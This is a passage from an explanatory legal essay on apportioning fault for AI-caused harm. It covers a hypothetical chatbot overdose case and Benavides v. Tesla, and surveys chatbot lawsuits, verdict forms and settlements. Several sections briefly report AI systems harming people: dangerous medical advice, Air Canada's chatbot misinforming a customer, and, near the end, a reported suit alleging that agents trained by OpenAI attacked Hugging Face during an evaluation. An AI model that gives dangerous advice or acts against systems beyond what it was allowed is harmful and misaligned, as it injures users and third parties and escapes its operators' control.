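If this is right, the caregiver in the dosing case is most likely to be blamed at the beginning. Anyone reading the chat log can immediately see that the question left out the kidney disease, but finding out what the fine-tune removed takes expert testing. Clinic staff could be blamed too. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a nurse who takes the blame for not catching a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation. Early blame can also influence whom a victim sues, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) notes that the nearest operator is often the easiest person to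 sue, even when others are more culpable. But Elish was writing about public blame, not legal liability, and a trial gives the other side time to present evidence about the rest of the chain.

### What a trial would add

In court, lawyers would contest many of the facts that the invented cases presented as settled. For example, participants read that forensic tests had traced the leaked manuscript to the editor's upload, a finding that rival experts would dispute in front of real jurors.

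Mock-jury research on radiologists suggests that one piece of expert evidence can change many verdicts. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), half the participants sided with the patient when a radiologist and an AI had both missed a brain bleed. When participants also learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, only a third did. In a later experiment reported by AJMC (2026), the radiologist overruled an AI that had flagged an abnormality. Jurors were less likely to side with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once without the AI and again with it. A clinic could therefore influence its share of fault by showing that its staff had checked the chatbot's advice properly.

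Participants in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues and by Carro and Lagnado also answered alone. Real jurors have to discuss the case, and one might persuade the others that the company is to blame for the chatbot's fault, or that the caregiver should have known better. All of Nguyen and colleagues' participants had at least a bachelor's degree, unlike most American juries. Carro and Lagnado's ratings cannot be converted into percentages of fault because they did not have to add up to 100, so a participant could rate every party at 80.

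Neither experiment included a fine-tuner. To learn how a jury would divide blame for the overdose, researchers would have to show groups of mock jurors the chatbot's answers with and without the fine-tune, let both sides argue about them, and ask each group for one set of percentages for the developer, the fine-tuner, the clinic and the caregiver.

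## What courts have decided so far

In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida case about a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), this was the first federal jury verdict on a fatal accident involving Autopilot.

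### The crash and the parties

The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited its cruise control to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. A message on the screen warned that the cruise control would no longer brake.

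McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alarm or use its emergency brakes.

Angulo and the estate of Benavides Leon sued Tesla. McGee had already settled with them and was not a defendant, but the jury could still assign him a share of responsibility. Tesla had designed the driving software, the driver-monitoring system and the warnings, work that a developer, a fine-tuner and a deployer might otherwise have split. The jury therefore had to divide responsibility only between Tesla as the maker and McGee as the user.

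### What the logs could prove

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot's design was defective because it could be used on roads Tesla had not designed it for, did too little to keep drivers attentive, and failed to warn or brake for obstacles it had detected. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

The best causal evidence concerned driver attentiveness. Autopilot checked for hands on the steering wheel and switched off for the rest of the drive if the driver ignored several warnings. Tesla called this a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, according to the car's logs. He often got around them by pulling over, putting the car in park and starting again, which took him two and a half minutes on average. On the drive that ended in the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

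Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, concluded that the system would have prevented the crash if it had suspended Autopilot for a week after each strikeout. Tesla objected that a different rule would have changed McGee's earlier strikeouts too, so nobody could know whether a suspension would have been in force that night.

Judge Beth Bloom found the objection persuasive but still let the jury hear Moore's opinion. She reasoned that McGee would have been more likely to be watching the road, because he would either have driven more carefully to avoid a suspension or carried on as before and probably lost Autopilot. But a driver without Autopilot can also drop a phone, and Moore conceded that other drivers run that stop sign without it. The logs were good evidence that the design made a crash more likely, but weaker evidence that a better design would have prevented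 this one.

Much of the uncertainty comes from changing the rule for all three months. As with any replay, an investigator can start from a later point, here the strikeout on the last drive. If the car had refused to restart Autopilot after that strikeout, McGee would have had to steer for the rest of the journey, whatever had happened in earlier weeks. The only remaining question is whether he would have reached for the phone anyway.

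Moore's evidence about how drivers react to suspensions was weaker. He had talked to Tesla owners but kept no record of their names or the dates. Bloom agreed with Tesla that this was hardly an "empirical study", but held that an engineer may also rely on experience. She added that Tesla itself had since introduced a seven-day suspension, which made it hard to argue that suspensions do not affect drivers.

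### Crash tests as a kind of replay

Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, partially re-enacted the crash with a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo from the 2019 model year to show that no car then on sale would have avoided it. The plaintiffs wanted the tests excluded because the conditions differed from the real crash's.

Bloom applied a rule called substantial similarity, under which a re-enactment must resemble the original closely enough for a fair comparison on the point in dispute. She ruled on each phase separately:

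| Phase | Conditions | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Daylight, 25 mph, approaching the back of a target in the same lane | Excluded |
| 2 | Night, about 60 mph, approaching the side of a target vehicle, with the driver swerving away at the end | Admitted |
| 3 | Night, a robot driver, a black 2010 Tahoe behind road signs, and a flashing light timed to match the original | Admitted |

Harrington had left the test cars' driver-assistance systems off, which remained an important difference. Tesla said this was accurate because McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator, but the plaintiffs said Autopilot's relevant safety features were still working. Bloom left that dispute to the jury because she could not decide which test would be faithful without resolving it.

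The tests were relevant only to whether Tesla should have built a car that braked in those conditions. Harrington did not test a Model S, and testing a different car could not show what McGee would have done if Autopilot had locked him out.

A court could treat a replay of the dosing conversation in much the same way. A newer base model would be a serious difference if the dispute was about the developer's model. The newer model might matter less if the only question was whether the clinic's tool would have blocked a 500 mg dose. If the parties disagreed about whether the tool had been on, a judge could follow Bloom and let the jury settle that before deciding how much weight to give the replay.

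### Whether a judge would admit data attribution

Federal judges admit expert evidence if the expert is qualified, the method is reliable and the testimony would help the jury. The standard is named after the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993. On reliability, judges usually consider four factors:

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
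- its known or potential rate of error
- whether specialists generally accept it

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning should do well on these factors because both sides can repeat the test and calculate its margin of error. An ablation that switches one tool on and off has the same advantages if someone has preserved the system.

Influence scores for individual training examples are more doubtful, because their error rate is unknown for a model that is too expensive to retrain. A judge might admit the scores to explain why an expert examined certain examples, but exclude them as proof of how much those examples contributed.

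*Benavides* suggests that imperfect technical evidence can still reach a jury. Bloom emphasised that an expert's method must be reliable but the conclusion need not be certain, and that cross-examination is the usual way to expose weaknesses. But she excluded some of Moore's other opinions because they lacked a reliable method. Once evidence is admitted, the plaintiff must still persuade the jury that the defect more likely than not contributed to the harm.

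### When an expert cannot separate the components

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who also testified for the plaintiffs, thought the car had malfunctioned because it detected the obstacles but did nothing. She could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed independently. The plaintiffs said the systems depended heavily on one another and called the relationship between them "opaque".

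This uncertainty barely weakened the plaintiffs' case because Tesla was responsible for both systems. If different companies had supplied the braking software and Autopilot, each could have blamed the other, and the plaintiffs might have been unable to prove a case against either. To resolve the uncertainty, an investigator would have to rerun the car's software with Autopilot on and off and compare how the brakes responded.

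The verdict does not divide Tesla's 33% among the alleged defects either. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the verdict does not show which theory the jurors accepted, so the court must order a new trial if even one theory lacked sufficient evidence. A verdict form with a separate question for each defect would have avoided that problem and given the company more useful information about what to fix.

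### Recovering the crash data

The plaintiffs' experts depended on data that Tesla had controlled. In a Bloomberg podcast that Tesla attached to its motion, Cummings said that someone had deleted the car's recording of its surroundings and that a forensics specialist had recovered it. She said the recording showed that the car had detected the end of the road several seconds before the crash.

Tesla denied any cover-up and pointed out that Bloom had earlier rejected the argument that the company withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith. But two months after the motion, the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Tesla had told the plaintiffs that the recovered data did not exist.

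The recording was important because McGee, who was looking down, could not testify about what the car had detected. If a hosted chatbot's log is deleted, there may be no local copy for a specialist to recover.

### "Blame the driver"

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone had caused the crash. He admitted that he would have seen the stop sign if he had looked up, that he knew the car would not stop for it, and that driving safely was his job. His hands had been on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. Tesla argued that Autopilot had at most given him an opportunity to be careless.

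Bloom had rejected this argument before the trial, because an injury can have several legal causes. McGee had also testified that he expected Autopilot to avoid a collision, and there was evidence that the design encouraged drivers to rely on it too much. Part of the plaintiffs' case was therefore that Tesla had contributed to his distraction. The federal road-safety regulator had found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and that its name could lead them to trust it too much.

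Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that Tesla's defence partly worked, since the jury assigned McGee twice as much responsibility as Tesla. Tesla still considers its 33% share far too high and argued in its motion that McGee's share should be close to 100%.

No calculation lies behind the 33%, but the Shapley value gives some idea of what it would mean as a purely causal share. Suppose that an attentive driver would certainly have avoided the crash, and that a better design would have prevented it with probability q. If Tesla's fault comes first, it adds nothing, because a careful driver would have stopped. If it comes second, it adds q. Tesla's share is the average of the two:

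Tesla's share = q / 2

A 33% share therefore corresponds to about a two-in-three chance that a safer design would have prevented the crash. If that chance had to exceed 50% for the design to count as a cause, Tesla's share would be between 25% and 50%, and the verdict falls within that range. A share close to zero would imply that the design probably made no difference. This check is rough because jurors also consider how badly each party behaved.

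Tesla's defence failed here because the victims had done nothing wrong. If McGee, who was 67% at fault, had been the victim, he would have recovered nothing in most states. According to Marquette's analysis, most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, so the same defence can succeed completely in a typical fatal crash even if a jury finds a defect.

### How one-third became $243 million

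The jury valued the losses at $129 million. Tesla owed 33% of that amount, as the figures in its motion show:

| Plaintiff | Full loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's estate | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

Tesla did not have to cover the other $86.43 million, which was McGee's share, so the plaintiffs had only Tesla's payment and whatever McGee had paid to settle.

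The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. It imposed them on Tesla alone, so McGee's 67% share of the responsibility did not reduce them. Tesla owed $242.57 million in total, nearly twice the value of the whole loss, although the jury found it one-third responsible for the crash.

Tesla argued that the division of fault should limit the punitive damages as well. Florida normally caps them at three times the compensatory damages awarded to each plaintiff. If "awarded" means Tesla's $42.57 million, the cap is $127.71 million. If it means the full $129 million, the cap is $387 million and the jury's figure is well below it. Tesla also argued that the U.S. Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of its compensatory share. These are the possible totals if that share stays the same:

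| Punitive damages | Tesla pays in total |
|---|---|
| $200 million, as the jury decided | $242.57 million |
| Three times Tesla's share | $170.28 million |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $85.14 million |
| None | $42.57 million |

If Tesla is right about the Florida cap, each percentage point of fault matters much more. Moving one point from McGee to Tesla would add $1.29 million to the compensatory damages Tesla owes and raise the cap by $3.87 million, a total of $5.16 million. Yet jurors have no precise way to choose between 33% and 35%.

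Tesla argues that, without this reading, a defendant 1% at fault for a $300,000 loss would owe $3,000 in compensation but could face $900,000 in punitive damages. That would be a strange result. But if Tesla's design was a but-for cause, it caused the whole injury, not just a third of it, so the cap could reasonably be based on the whole loss.

Cummings, who was not in the jury room, thought the $200 million in punitive damages was the jurors' reaction to the missing data. If so, Tesla has a good reason to complain, because Bloom had ruled that this evidence was not relevant to punitive damages. The jurors heard it because she let the plaintiffs' lawyers use it to argue that Tesla knew its product was defective.

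### The February ruling and the appeal

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She held that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court.

In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking that court to reverse the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share. Business groups also supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety technology without adding several others, and that manufacturers will respond by leaving such technologies out. They also warn that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for things that are not there and be hit from behind.

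The trade-off argument is a serious objection to the claim about braking, but a much weaker one to the claim about strikeouts, because a longer suspension does not make a car brake for obstacles that aren't there.

New legislation could limit such claims even if Tesla loses the appeal. Electrek reports that a Florida bill, SB 1616, would have restricted the liability of makers of advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again.

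### Meta, YouTube and the verdict form

In *K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube* (March 2026), a California jury assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube for harm that the plaintiff blamed on the design of their platforms. Neither company had built its product on the other's, so the jury did not have to divide responsibility between a system's developer and a company that modified it.

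Meta's and YouTube's shares add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for the platforms that settled before the trial, or for the plaintiff or the family, whom a jury might also have thought partly responsible. If jurors could have given these others a share but didn't, the split is a judgment that the others were not at fault. If the verdict form listed only Meta and YouTube, the split shows only how the jury compared those two.

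In the dosing case, if the form left off the fine-tuner and the jury kept the other shares in the same ratio, the developer would owe $33,333 under several liability instead of $20,000, even though its conduct and the evidence were the same.

Defendants therefore want the verdict form to list absent parties, while plaintiffs usually want them left out. In *Benavides*, omitting McGee would have made Tesla responsible for all $129 million in compensatory damages.

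### Claims over chatbots and AI agents

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closer to the question of how to divide responsibility among several parties. A mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbots after her teenage son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which she said had contributed to the technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims against Google to go forward.

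At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The ruling therefore shows that an upstream company can face such a claim, but it does not establish what Google contributed or how much. The parties later settled, so no jury divided responsibility between the two companies.

*Raine v. OpenAI* also concerns a teenager's suicide. OpenAI has argued that the teenager misused ChatGPT in ways its terms of use prohibited. This resembles Tesla's argument about McGee, but here the user was also the victim, so any share of fault a jury assigned him could reduce what his family recovers. If his share were 67%, the family would still recover a third of its losses, because California sets no level of fault above which a victim recovers nothing. If OpenAI could have foreseen the misuse, it would have trouble arguing that the misuse ended its responsibility entirely.

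In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this. The customer brought his claim only against the airline, which was the deployer, so the tribunal did not need to decide whether the model, its instructions or the airline's web pages had produced the error.

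California's suit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face began only in November 2026. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported that month. Because OpenAI both trained the agents and ran the evaluation, the court could find it liable without separating the contribution of the training from that of the evaluation.

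None of these cases has divided fault among a separate base-model developer, fine-tuner, deployer and user. *Benavides* divided fault between one maker and one user, and *K.G.M.* between two makers. *Garcia* might have divided it between an upstream and a downstream company if the case had reached a verdict.

### Why so few divisions reach a verdict

Tesla rejected an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). The offer was more than Tesla's eventual share of the compensatory damages but less than a quarter of the full judgment. A settlement would have kept Tesla's percentage of fault out of the public record and left later courts and companies without a verdict to learn from.

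A settlement with one party affects the others. Suppose the fine-tuner in the dosing case settles with the patient for $15,000, and a jury later assigns it 40% of the fault. Under several liability, the patient cannot recover the remaining $25,000 of that share from anyone. The developer and the clinic would also benefit from blaming the fine-tuner, which might no longer be in court to defend itself. A patient who settles before learning what the fine-tune changed therefore risks accepting too little.

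Companies that divide losses by contract may also agree to resolve disputes in private arbitration. If the developer had to reimburse the clinic, an arbitrator might hear detailed evidence about the model and the fine-tune without publishing any of it. Only the companies, and not future victims, would learn how the arbitrator had divided the loss.

Insolvency can keep a party out of the trial. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing normally halts lawsuits against the company, and people it has injured have to claim alongside its other creditors. Those people can usually continue their lawsuits against the remaining defendants. But the bankrupt company may be the one with the training records, and it has little reason to spend money proving that its share of the fault was 20% instead of 40%.
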